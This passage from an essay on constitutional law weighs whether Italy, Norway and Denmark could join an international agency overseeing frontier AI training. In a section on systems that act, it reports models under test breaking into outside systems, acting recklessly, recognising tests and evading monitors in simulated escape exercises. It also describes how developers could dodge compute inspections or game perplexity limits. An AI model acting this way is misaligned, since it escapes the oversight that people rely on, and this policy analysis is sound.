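An order sent straight to the company would clearly be a transfer, and probably not a minor one. The government's case would be helped by the narrowness of the field and by how few companies in Norway could be affected. But deciding whether anyone may build a powerful AI system is closer to the large choices that ACER could not make, such as whether to license a power plant, than to allocating capacity on a cable. The Norwegian authorities could also do little to repair the damage if the agency was wrong. An agency that applied a compute threshold would have less discretion than one that judged how dangerous a model was, and that difference might decide a close case. A power to demand documents and fine companies for withholding them would be much easier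 to classify as minor after the 2026 law on subsidies.

Norway may have to answer a similar question about the EU AI Act. Its own AI law was still not in place in August, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), and the Storting must consent before the Act can bind Norway through the EEA. If ESA received the Commission's power to have models taken off the market, the government would struggle to call that transfer of power minor.

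### Denmark's section 20

Section 20 of the Danish Constitution of 1953 allows Denmark to delegate state powers "to such extent as shall be provided by statute". The recipient must be an international authority set up by mutual agreement with other states to promote international legal order and cooperation. A bill to delegate powers needs the votes of five sixths of all members of the Danish Parliament, or 150 out of 179. If it wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a binding referendum. The bill is defeated if a majority of those voting say no and the no votes come from at least 30% of the electorate.

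The words "to such extent" became important after the Maastricht Treaty. Danish voters narrowly rejected the treaty in June 1992, then approved it in May 1993 after Denmark won exemptions from parts of it, including the single currency. A group of citizens sued the prime minister, Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, arguing that the treaty left the Community's powers too vague. They objected especially to a clause that let the member governments, if unanimous, pursue Community goals where the treaty gave no specific power.

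The Danish Supreme Court ruled against the challengers on 6 April 1998 but set firm limits on transfers of power. The statute must identify which fields and what kinds of power Denmark is transferring, though it may use broad categories. An international organisation may not decide for itself how far its powers extend. The Court accepted the disputed clause partly because Denmark could veto any use of it that went too far. It added that Danish judges may refuse to apply an EU act that clearly exceeds what Denmark has transferred, and that Denmark may not transfer so much power that it ceases to be an independent state.

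The same court applied these limits in 2016, when it declined to enforce an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination in a dispute over severance pay because the Danish statute on EU membership gave it no basis to do so. An AI agency with authority over large training runs could probably adjust its compute threshold without a new Danish statute, but it could not decide by itself to start regulating chip design.

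Section 20 also applies to courts. The Unified Patent Court hears disputes over European patents, and its judgments bind companies directly, so the Danish Justice Ministry concluded that joining it required the section 20 procedure. The Danish People's Party and the left-wing Red-Green Alliance opposed membership. Together they held 34 seats, four more than they needed to block a five-sixths majority, so the question went to voters on 25 May 2014. They approved it by 62.5% to 37.5%, on a turnout of about 56%.

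### The three clauses compared

| | Italy | Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Simple majority in both chambers | Three quarters, or a simple majority for minor transfers | Five sixths, or a simple majority and a referendum |
| Defined scope | Not required by the text | Limited field | Extent set by statute |
| Equality | Equal terms with other states | Membership required; equal participation is one test of a minor transfer | Mutual agreement with other states |
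| Purpose | Peace and justice among nations | Peace and security, or legal order and cooperation | Legal order and cooperation |
| Judicial review | Constitutional Court can annul part of the execution law | Courts review the procedure but give weight to Parliament's view in doubtful cases | Courts review the transfer and can refuse acts that exceed it |

An AI agency would meet the purpose test more easily in Norway or Denmark than in Italy, because almost any treaty promotes cooperation. Of the three, only Italy requires equal terms. If it won the vote, a Danish government could accept a treaty that gave the United States and China special privileges, and section 20 would not require it to justify them.

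### Speed or lasting consent

The ACER case suggests that the parliamentary vote rarely causes the delay in transferring powers, which weakens the argument that transfers should be easy because frontier AI changes within months. The EU adopted its energy package in 2009, but the EEA countries did not agree on how to apply it until 2017. The Storting approved it in March 2018. It took effect only in October 2019, after Iceland had also consented, and by then the EU had adopted the next package. A three-quarters rule would have added little to those ten years unless the vote had failed.

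Choosing the easier procedure can cause delay. Italy joined the patent court through an ordinary law in 2016. Germany's Parliament approved it too, but in 2020 the German Constitutional Court annulled the approval because it lacked a two-thirds majority. Parliament had to vote again, and the patent court did not open until June 2023, nine years after the Danish referendum.

A better argument against strict procedures is that voters or legislators may reject the transfer. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000 and closer cooperation on policing and justice in 2015. The exemptions Denmark won after 1992 suited the Danes, but an AI treaty could fail if several governments lost referendums and then asked for exemptions. A minority in one host state could also keep that state out of an agency that every other country needed it to join.

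Broad consent may nevertheless make a transfer last longer. Norwegians were still arguing over ACER in April 2023, when the Storting rejected a proposal to leave it, and in January 2025 the Centre Party quit the government over the next energy package. High electricity prices explain much of that anger, and a larger majority in 2018 would not have lowered them. The EEA agreement, which passed by 130 votes to 35 in 1992, also still has opponents, but it has lasted for more than thirty years.

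A state writing a new clause could require a larger majority to transfer more significant powers. A simple majority might be enough to let an AI agency collect information and inspect declared data centres, while a larger one would be needed to let it issue licences and stop orders. Norway already has a rough version of this system, but the government and the Storting's majority decide in each case whether a power is minor, and both usually want the treaty to pass. Listing the powers in the constitution would remove that discretion, though a list written today could soon omit the most important powers.

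## How overseeing AI differs from overseeing war, trade or weapons materials

A constitutional list of an AI agency's powers could soon go out of date because AI changes so fast. The outside bodies Italy has accepted so far mostly supervise physical goods, such as steel, barley, uranium and toxic chemicals. A kilogram of enriched uranium is as dangerous today as it was in 1957. An AI model is a file of numbers that people can copy, and making an equally capable one takes less computing power every year.

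### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can weigh the material at a nuclear plant, but a training run leaves nothing to weigh, and the chips look the same afterwards. Inspectors would have to rely on evidence from the chips, the power supply and the operator's records. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart reviewed possible methods of inspection, assuming that a well-funded government was trying to cheat.

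| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips, with cameras to see that none leave | How much computing power a declared site holds | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are doing | Usable at once if states admit inspectors |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | Chips whose secret key somebody has extracted | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
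| Power measurements | How hard a site is working | Whether it is training a model or serving customers | Hard to rely on against a determined cheat |
| Records of computation, which inspectors partly re-run | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Work on chips outside the records | Needs a data centre that all sides trust |

Inspectors would be looking for large numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, and both can be roughly estimated. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then need about 32,000 chips for three months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) puts the power needs of xAI's Colossus, then the largest known AI data centre, at 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that rate the run would need nearly 50 megawatts,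 which is hard to hide. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only about 5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use.

A cheat could also divide the work among smaller sites. On the figures above, five sites with 5,000 chips each could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months if the links between sites did not slow the work. Inspectors might therefore have to watch small sites too. They could also restrict the data links between groups of chips, which would hinder joint training but still let the chips answer users' questions, since that requires far less traffic. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

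Checking records of chip use is the closest equivalent to accounting for nuclear material. The operator logs what each chip did, and inspectors repeat some of the calculations elsewhere to see whether they get the same result. The site passes if the chip hours left unverified are too few for a forbidden run. But repeating a calculation requires the developer's code and data, so both sides must trust the place where it happens. Scher and Thiergart consider that hard to achieve, and they judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

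AI chips are scarce and countable, which is the best reply to these difficulties. Belfield points out that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could start counting at the factory and follow each chip to its data centre, instead of searching the world for secret sites. They would still have to find the chips sold before the count began.

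Oversight that relies on counting is better suited to a standing agency than to occasional conferences of governments, because a count is useful only while someone keeps it up to date. After a gap like the one in Iran, inspectors would have to find everything again.

### A threshold that ages

A count of chips shows how much computation a state could carry out, but not how much a dangerous model requires. Epoch AI, a research group, uses "software efficiency" to mean developers' ability to reach the same capability with less training computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that initially needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations will need 10<sup>25</sup>/g<sup>n</sup> after n years.

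Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. At that rate, the capability would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after two years and 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after four. Two years later, a run that used 3,200 chips for three months would need only 400, few enough to fit in one room. If g were 10, the requirement would fall to 10<sup>23</sup> in two years, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

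The 2024 estimate may now be too low. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up work on them. He said a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported a California safety law, but since June it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>.

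This is awkward for any treaty that relies on counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for such agreements, because they assume that nobody can do much harm with the smaller clusters they leave unmonitored. Another user replied that a claim about "most" models leaves open the possibility that the largest ones used more. McCandlish still considers computing power an important basis of AI research. But chips will stay scarce enough for a treaty to control only if a dangerous training run needs a great many of them.

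A threshold also has two conflicting purposes. Belfield expected it to rise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. But to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability, it would have to fall by a factor of g every year, and it would cover more and more companies. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October that a draft American bill with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

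Sacks has a point about cost, but a dangerous model is no less dangerous because a small company trained it. The agency could require only a short report from developers whose models are just above the threshold, and save inspections for the most capable models. The threshold would go out of date and need frequent revision, which a treaty conference could hardly provide. This is a reason to create a permanent body that can change its own technical rules and that considers more than computation.

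### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different trigger in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token, or piece of text. Lower values are better, and a value of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call this measure pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

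Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as extra computation, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, a group that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

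Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called on AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up.

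Davidmanheim objected that the figures can't be compared between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token, so its models would look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff answered that this was easy to adjust for, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman raised the harder objection that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing its useful abilities.

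The measure also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models had improved greatly. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

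In his reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan, 2026). His main argument was that loss does not reliably track capability. Faisal (2026) gives the supporting numbers in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Barring models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

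Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He preferred to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of development work should get at least as much attention as the usual scores.

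Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had never proposed that. Capability scores also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A third option is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted a definition of capabilities research that companies could not easily escape by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

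The better triggers require deeper access than a compute threshold does. Inspectors can estimate the computation available at a site from its chips and power supply. But they can measure perplexity only by running the raw model on a text its developer has never seen, and they can apply Westover and Sheffield's definition only if they know what each large computation is for. An agency would be well placed to keep the test texts secret, though states would have to give up more control than under a compute threshold.

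### Private firms in a few countries

Governments command armies and own nuclear weapons, but companies do most of the work on frontier AI. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that American companies, not the American government, currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. Pilz and colleagues studied 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In this respect, AI is more like the steel industry that the High Authority supervised than like war.

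Foreign governments may not see the companies as private. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest also warn that a rival government might take extreme preventive action if it thought American AI threatened its survival. Supervising the companies could therefore ease tension between states, even if no state owned the models.

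The companies are concentrated in very few countries. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%, though the sample may have missed many Chinese sites. An agency could cover most frontier training by inspecting two countries and, by Belfield's estimate, five to ten companies. It would cost less to run than the IAEA but be much easier to undermine, because it would have little to inspect if the United States and China stayed out.

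Control of an AI model stays concentrated only until its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, anybody could download it. Within a month, the American company Perplexity AI had retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the new version. That change was fairly harmless, but other people can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it too.

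States can destroy chemical weapons because they know where the weapons are. Once a model's weights are published, an order to destroy them would affect only those who chose to obey it. Limiting the supply of chips would not change this, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Open weights therefore weaken the case for an agency that steps in only after release. An agency that acted earlier still could not stop a developer outside its membership from publishing a similar model.

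### What inspectors would see

An inspector at a chemical plant may learn a trade secret, but someone who steals an AI model's weights has the whole product. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Giving foreign inspectors access to the weights would increase the risk of theft.

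A leak would also defeat the agency's purpose by spreading the model that governments wanted to control. Even summary figures are sensitive. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's perplexity because it would show competitors where the company stood, and McCandlish acknowledged a similar drawback when he disclosed how much computation Anthropic used.

Managed access, which lets chemical plants cover secret equipment during inspections, works badly for AI when the secret is the model's weights and those are what inspectors need to test. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure section of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that inspectors get the result without seeing the weights. They doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined government. Belfield describes a simpler proposal, which is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips.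 A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

Some companies say they are willing to go further. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would check how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But the offer is voluntary, and Anthropic would probably give less access to inspectors from a rival country.

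For now, the danger of leaks is a serious argument against giving an international agency general access to model weights, but a weaker one against letting it count chips or send challenges. If inspectors need to test models, a permanent agency with vetted staff and its own secure facilities would be safer than a new team for every visit.

### Systems that act

Uranium behaves the same whether or not an inspector is measuring it, but AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. They can also take actions that their developers did not intend. By September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed break-ins by models under test. In four cases that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.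 Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents strengthen the case for an agency. The models did harm across company boundaries and probably could have done so across national borders, so one government's rules may not protect its neighbours. The failures also happened during testing, which the EU AI Act may not cover. An agency with a permanent incident desk could warn other developers within hours.

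They also make inspection less reliable. Developers often supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escape exercises, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests.

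A good test result on the day of an inspection would therefore prove less than a clean measurement at a nuclear plant. Inspectors would also need to examine how the developer contains its models, who reads the monitoring logs and what happens after an alarm. Scher and Thiergart recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protection, because insiders can reveal practices that no instrument detects. Counting the developer's chips would help very little here, since a model that has already escaped may be running on chips that belong to someone else.

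Unlike uranium, AI could also help with its own supervision. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a secret model and report only whether it complied. Developers could train models to refuse work that would break an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought such training was probably feasible for the models of 2024, given a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. An agency that relied on this training would first have to solve much of the problem that led governments to want oversight.

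## Two versions of an AI agency tested against Article 11

No court has ruled on whether Article 11 would let Italy join an international AI agency, so any answer requires applying existing law to a hypothetical treaty. Comparing two such treaties, one modest and one ambitious, shows how much the answer depends on the agency's powers.

### The two agencies

Agency A receives declarations and inspects data centres. Member states must declare every data centre on their territory that has more than 1,000 advanced AI chips, and every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Agency staff may enter a declared data centre on 24 hours' notice, count the chips and compare the operator's records with the declaration. They may not demand a model's weights. If they find a breach, they report it to the member states, which decide what to do. Each member has one vote.

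Agency B has the same powers and two more. A firm needs the agency's licence before it starts a run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the agency can order any firm to stop a run. Both decisions bind the firm directly. The agency's board can change the threshold, but the United States and China can each veto the board's decisions.

Real proposals use similar figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including four that would ban training runs above specific limits, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Three of these four also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, which is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in two of them and 10<sup>22</sup> in MIRI's draft treaty.

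### Which powers limit sovereignty

In Frontini, the Corte costituzionale said that Article 11 permits limits on the state's legislative, executive and judicial functions. Agency A would affect only the executive function, while Agency B would affect at least two of the three.

| Power | Agency | Does it limit Italian sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive declarations | A and B | Hardly, since Italian officials collect the information under Italian law |
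| Inspect declared data centres | A and B | Yes, because foreign officials do what only Italian ones could otherwise do |
| License training runs | B | Yes, because the agency makes an executive decision in Italy's place |
| Order a firm to stop | B | Yes, and the order takes effect without any Italian decision |
| Change the threshold | B | Yes, because other states can extend the legal duties of Italian firms |
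| Give its own tribunal the last word | B, if it has one | Yes, because Italian judges could no longer annul the agency's decisions |

### Peace among nations or product safety?

Both treaties could state in their preambles that they aim to stop AI from endangering peace, and after Frontini that might be enough. A more demanding judge could object that a dangerous AI model is a defective product and that preventing accidents is ordinary safety regulation. Medicines and aircraft also harm people across borders, yet few lawyers would say that licensing them ensures peace among nations. If every cross-border danger counted, the purpose test would exclude almost nothing.

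Frontier AI differs from aviation because a government may tolerate risks at home for fear of falling behind, or may even consider attacking a rival's programme. A country that builds unsafe aircraft does not push its neighbours into building worse ones. Inspections would let governments see that others were keeping to the agreed limits on AI, much as they do for nuclear material. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted the IAEA's unprecedented inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Italy's case for an AI agency would be weaker if few governments felt the same about AI.

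Agency A would therefore probably pass the purpose test, but Agency B might pass it only for some of its decisions. If Agency B refused a licence because a model could help people build weapons or could escape its developer's control, the refusal would protect other countries. But if it refused because the model gave poor medical advice, it would be dealing with a problem Italian law could handle alone. The treaty should limit the grounds for refusal to dangers that one country cannot contain.

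### Whether a weaker agency would do

In Frontini, the Constitutional Court referred to the limits on sovereignty that were necessary to set up a Community of European states. That necessity test is almost circular for Agency B, because a licensing agency always needs the power to license. A stricter court would ask whether an agency with fewer powers could achieve the same aim.

The alternatives to inspection are national reports and remote monitoring. National reports are only as reliable as the government that sends them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that remote monitoring is not ready, because the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. These include chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run kept to the rules. Until such tools exist, there is a good argument for sending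 inspectors into the building.

The same finding weakens the case for licensing. If nobody can reliably tell whether a firm is carrying out the run it described, the licence mainly restrains honest firms, and such a power is hard to call necessary. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

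Even if they are right, Agency B's supporters would have to explain why an Italian regulator could not issue the licences while the agency checked its work. Their best answer is that a government may approve almost anything when a company in its country is close to a breakthrough. This argument is convincing for the United States or China. Italy has no such company, but it could hardly expect those countries to accept licensing by the agency if it insisted on licensing its own firms.

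### Votes and vetoes

Agency A would easily meet the condition of equality, because every member would have one vote and face the same inspections. Agency B's vetoes are harder to defend. If the United States or China vetoed a change to the threshold, the existing one would still apply to them. But a veto over decisions about their own companies would let them escape the licensing system that Italy had accepted.

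*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than Agency B. Its Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. A run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in Lombardy could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing at the site. No Italian would have a similar say over a run in California. Italy could take part in the council's debates only if the council chose it.

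MIRI says this reflects geopolitical realities, and the council could later admit more members. But in Frontini the Constitutional Court accepted the limits on Italy's sovereignty partly because Italy had gained powers within the Community. MIRI's draft would give Italy very little in return, so Article 11 probably would not cover it. A rotating council seat with a vote would improve Italy's position considerably.

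### Whether an ordinary law is enough

If either treaty passed these tests, the Italian Parliament could approve it by ordinary law. In Frontini, the Constitutional Court drew no line between weak and strong powers, but it stressed that the EEC treaty set out in detail the subjects on which the Community could make rules. Agency B's treaty would need a similar list. A general power to take "all measures necessary for AI safety" would look much more like the unacceptable surrender of sovereignty that the judges who referred Frontini had feared. The EU would probably also have to sign the treaty or authorise Italy to do so, because the AI Act already regulates many of the same matters.

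A treaty admitted through Article 11 may depart from many constitutional rules, but not from the counter-limits. Access to a court and the ban on retroactive punishment are clearly counter-limits, but the status of free enterprise and free research is much less certain. *I controlimiti “comunitari” tra passato e presente* (Dolso, 2017) criticises how the Constitutional Court identified the counter-limits in its Taricco order.

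### Entering a data centre

Article 14 of the Italian Constitution would hardly hinder Agency A, because it allows special laws on inspections and Italian courts generally do not treat business premises as a home. The European Convention on Human Rights gives businesses more protection than Article 14 does.

In February 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Italgomme Pneumatici s.r.l. and others v. Italy* on tax inspections at thirteen businesses in and around Foggia and Bari. Local heads of the tax authority or the revenue police had authorised the visits, and several authorisations gave no reason beyond a wish to gather evidence. At one company, officers copied the data on the server. The court held that Italian law gave the inspectors "unfettered discretion". It accepted that inspectors might not need a judge's permission in advance, but held that businesses must then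 have an effective way to challenge the visit afterwards. In Italy, a business could challenge a visit in the tax courts only if the authorities later issued a tax demand, which could take years.

Law and Pluralism's *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others. v. Italy* (2025) records a second ruling to the same effect that December. Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that Italy must change its legislation to comply.

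Italy's execution law for Agency A should therefore explain how the agency chooses sites, require a written reason for each visit, limit what inspectors may copy, and let the operator go to court soon afterwards. A random draw among declared sites would probably count as a reason. Without such safeguards, the Strasbourg court could hold Italy responsible for a visit even if foreign inspectors carried it out. Since 2005, the court has presumed that a state respects the Convention when it carries out strict duties to an international organisation, as long as the organisation protects rights to an equivalent standard. So a good complaints procedure inside the agency would help protect Italy as well.

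A data centre also holds private messages. Article 15 allows the confidentiality of communication to be limited only by a judge's reasoned decision. Inspectors who came to count chips should not read employees' emails or users' conversations without such a decision.

### Free enterprise and free research

Article 41 makes private enterprise free but forbids it to damage health, the environment, safety, freedom or human dignity. It also requires Parliament to provide for suitable controls. A licence for a dangerous activity fits this wording well. An Italian firm would have a stronger complaint if the criteria were so vague that the agency could refuse anyone.

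Article 33 protects the freedom of science. Agency B would restrict research only at a scale that few universities could afford, and their researchers could still study and publish whatever they liked. MIRI's draft would come much closer to violating Article 33. It would limit developers to an approved list of techniques above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which 16 H100 chips could perform in under three weeks. This ban on new methods, in a field with so many peaceful uses, would be far broader than existing restrictions on chemical weapons research, which the draft's supporters could cite as a precedent.

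### Penalties for breaking the rules

Agency B's power to change its threshold could clash with Article 25, which bans retroactive punishment. Suppose the agency halves the threshold in March, while a company is partway through a training run that falls between the new and old thresholds. Italy could not punish the company for what it did before the change, and the treaty should give the company time to apply for a licence.

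Italian law may also limit how far a foreign board can define a crime. Parliament could create the offence and leave the exact threshold to the agency, much as Italian drug law leaves the list of banned substances to ministerial tables. The agency would have to publish a new threshold before anyone could be punished for exceeding it. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body make immediate threshold changes, lasting thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. Italy could apply such a change to licences at once, but it could not imprison anyone for work done before the change.

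Article II of the draft also assumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. That may be a practical rule between governments, but an Italian criminal court could not use it, because Article 27 of the Constitution requires courts to presume that a defendant is innocent.

### A stop order based on secret evidence

In a hypothetical case, a Milan company is six weeks into a licensed training run on 10,000 chips in Lombardy. It expects the run to reach about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after three months. Agency B orders the company to stop within a day, saying only that the run poses a serious risk to international security. The evidence comes from another member's intelligence service, which will not let the agency disclose it. If the company rents its chips for €2 an hour each, every idle day costs it €480,000.

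The company would probably first go to the regional administrative court in Rome. If an Italian authority had turned Agency B's order into a decision of its own, the judges could review that decision, because Article 113 lets people challenge any act of the Italian public administration. They could also suspend it within days. But the Italian authority would say that the treaty required the decision, and it might not have seen the evidence. If Agency B had sent the order directly to the company, Article 113 would not apply, under the Corte costituzionale's ruling in the San Michele case, and the agency would probably claim immunity.

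The company could then ask the judges to refer the execution law to the Constitutional Court, since it cannot apply to that court directly. It would rely on its right to a court under Article 24. Under judgment 238 of 2014, any limit on this right needs a "rigorous assessment" (Italyspractice's translation) of the public interest in the specific case. Preventing an AI catastrophe is clearly a strong enough interest, but a judge would have to see the evidence to assess whether this particular run threatened one.

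The Constitutional Court could therefore strike down the part of the execution law that made such orders binding. But constitutional cases often take a year or more, and by then the company might have lost its customers or funding. A case in Strasbourg would take even longer. The company could also ask the Italian state for compensation, but Article 42 requires this only for expropriation, and the company would still own its model and equipment.

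The agency would have serious reasons for secrecy, since disclosure could expose an informant or show other developers how to produce the dangerous capability. Italian law has put secrecy ahead of a trial before. In 2014 the Constitutional Court upheld the government's use of state secrecy in the prosecution of Italian intelligence officers over the CIA's 2003 kidnapping of Abu Omar, an Egyptian cleric, in Milan. But in 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had used secrecy to shield the people responsible.

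The EU's Court of Justice found a reasonable compromise in 2013, in a later case about the UN's terrorist list. The judges themselves decide whether there is a good reason to keep evidence from the person concerned. If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges too, the judges must decide the case on the evidence they have seen.

Agency B's treaty would need a tribunal that followed this rule. Its judges should have fixed terms, security clearance and access to all the agency's evidence. The company would receive a summary of the reasons, and a lawyer with clearance could examine the secret material on its behalf. The tribunal should give a provisional ruling within three days and a final one within about a month. Three days is the time limit Euratom uses when a firm refuses entry.

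The order should stay in force during those weeks. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the company could resume from the latest copy if it won. If a dangerous run continued, the damage might be irreversible. If the tribunal annulled the order, the agency should compensate the company for the lost time.

The tribunal could examine some decisions less closely. Under the coal and steel treaty, a firm that was fined could ask for a full review, but it could challenge a general decision only for misuse of power. Agency B's board could likewise have broad freedom to set the threshold, but much less when it acted against a single company.

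If the intelligence service refused to show its evidence even to the tribunal, the stop order should lapse after perhaps two weeks. Some governments would share less information as a result, and the agency might miss a real danger. But if one government's word were enough to stop a company, that government could use the agency against commercial rivals, and the Constitutional Court would have good reason to reject the agency's orders.

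### A model clause for another state

A country that wanted to prepare for such a treaty could adopt a more precise clause than Article 11:

> 1. To secure peace among nations, or to prevent grave harm that no state can prevent alone, the State may by treaty allow an international body to exercise public powers on its territory.
> 2. All parties to the treaty shall have the same duties. A party may have greater voting rights only if the treaty could not otherwise achieve its purpose, and no party may block inspections or orders on its own territory.
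> 3. The treaty shall list the body's powers and the activities to which they apply.
> 4. Powers to collect information or inspect require the approval of a majority of all members of Parliament. Powers to license, prohibit or stop an activity require the approval of two thirds.
> 5. Anyone directly affected by a decision may promptly challenge it before an independent court with access to all the evidence.
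> 6. Every ten years, Parliament shall vote on whether to remain a party. Unless a majority of all members approves, the Government shall give notice of withdrawal.

The purpose in the first paragraph includes "grave harm that no state can prevent alone", which settles the doubt about whether AI accidents concern peace. The words "no state can prevent alone" exclude ordinary consumer protection. The clause does not mention AI because any definition of AI would soon be out of date, and the country might need the same powers for a dangerous biological technology.

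On equality, requiring "the same duties" is deliberately stricter than Article 11. The United States and China could have extra votes but no exemption from inspection. This requirement would also have kept the country out of the United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the clause should apply only to future treaties.

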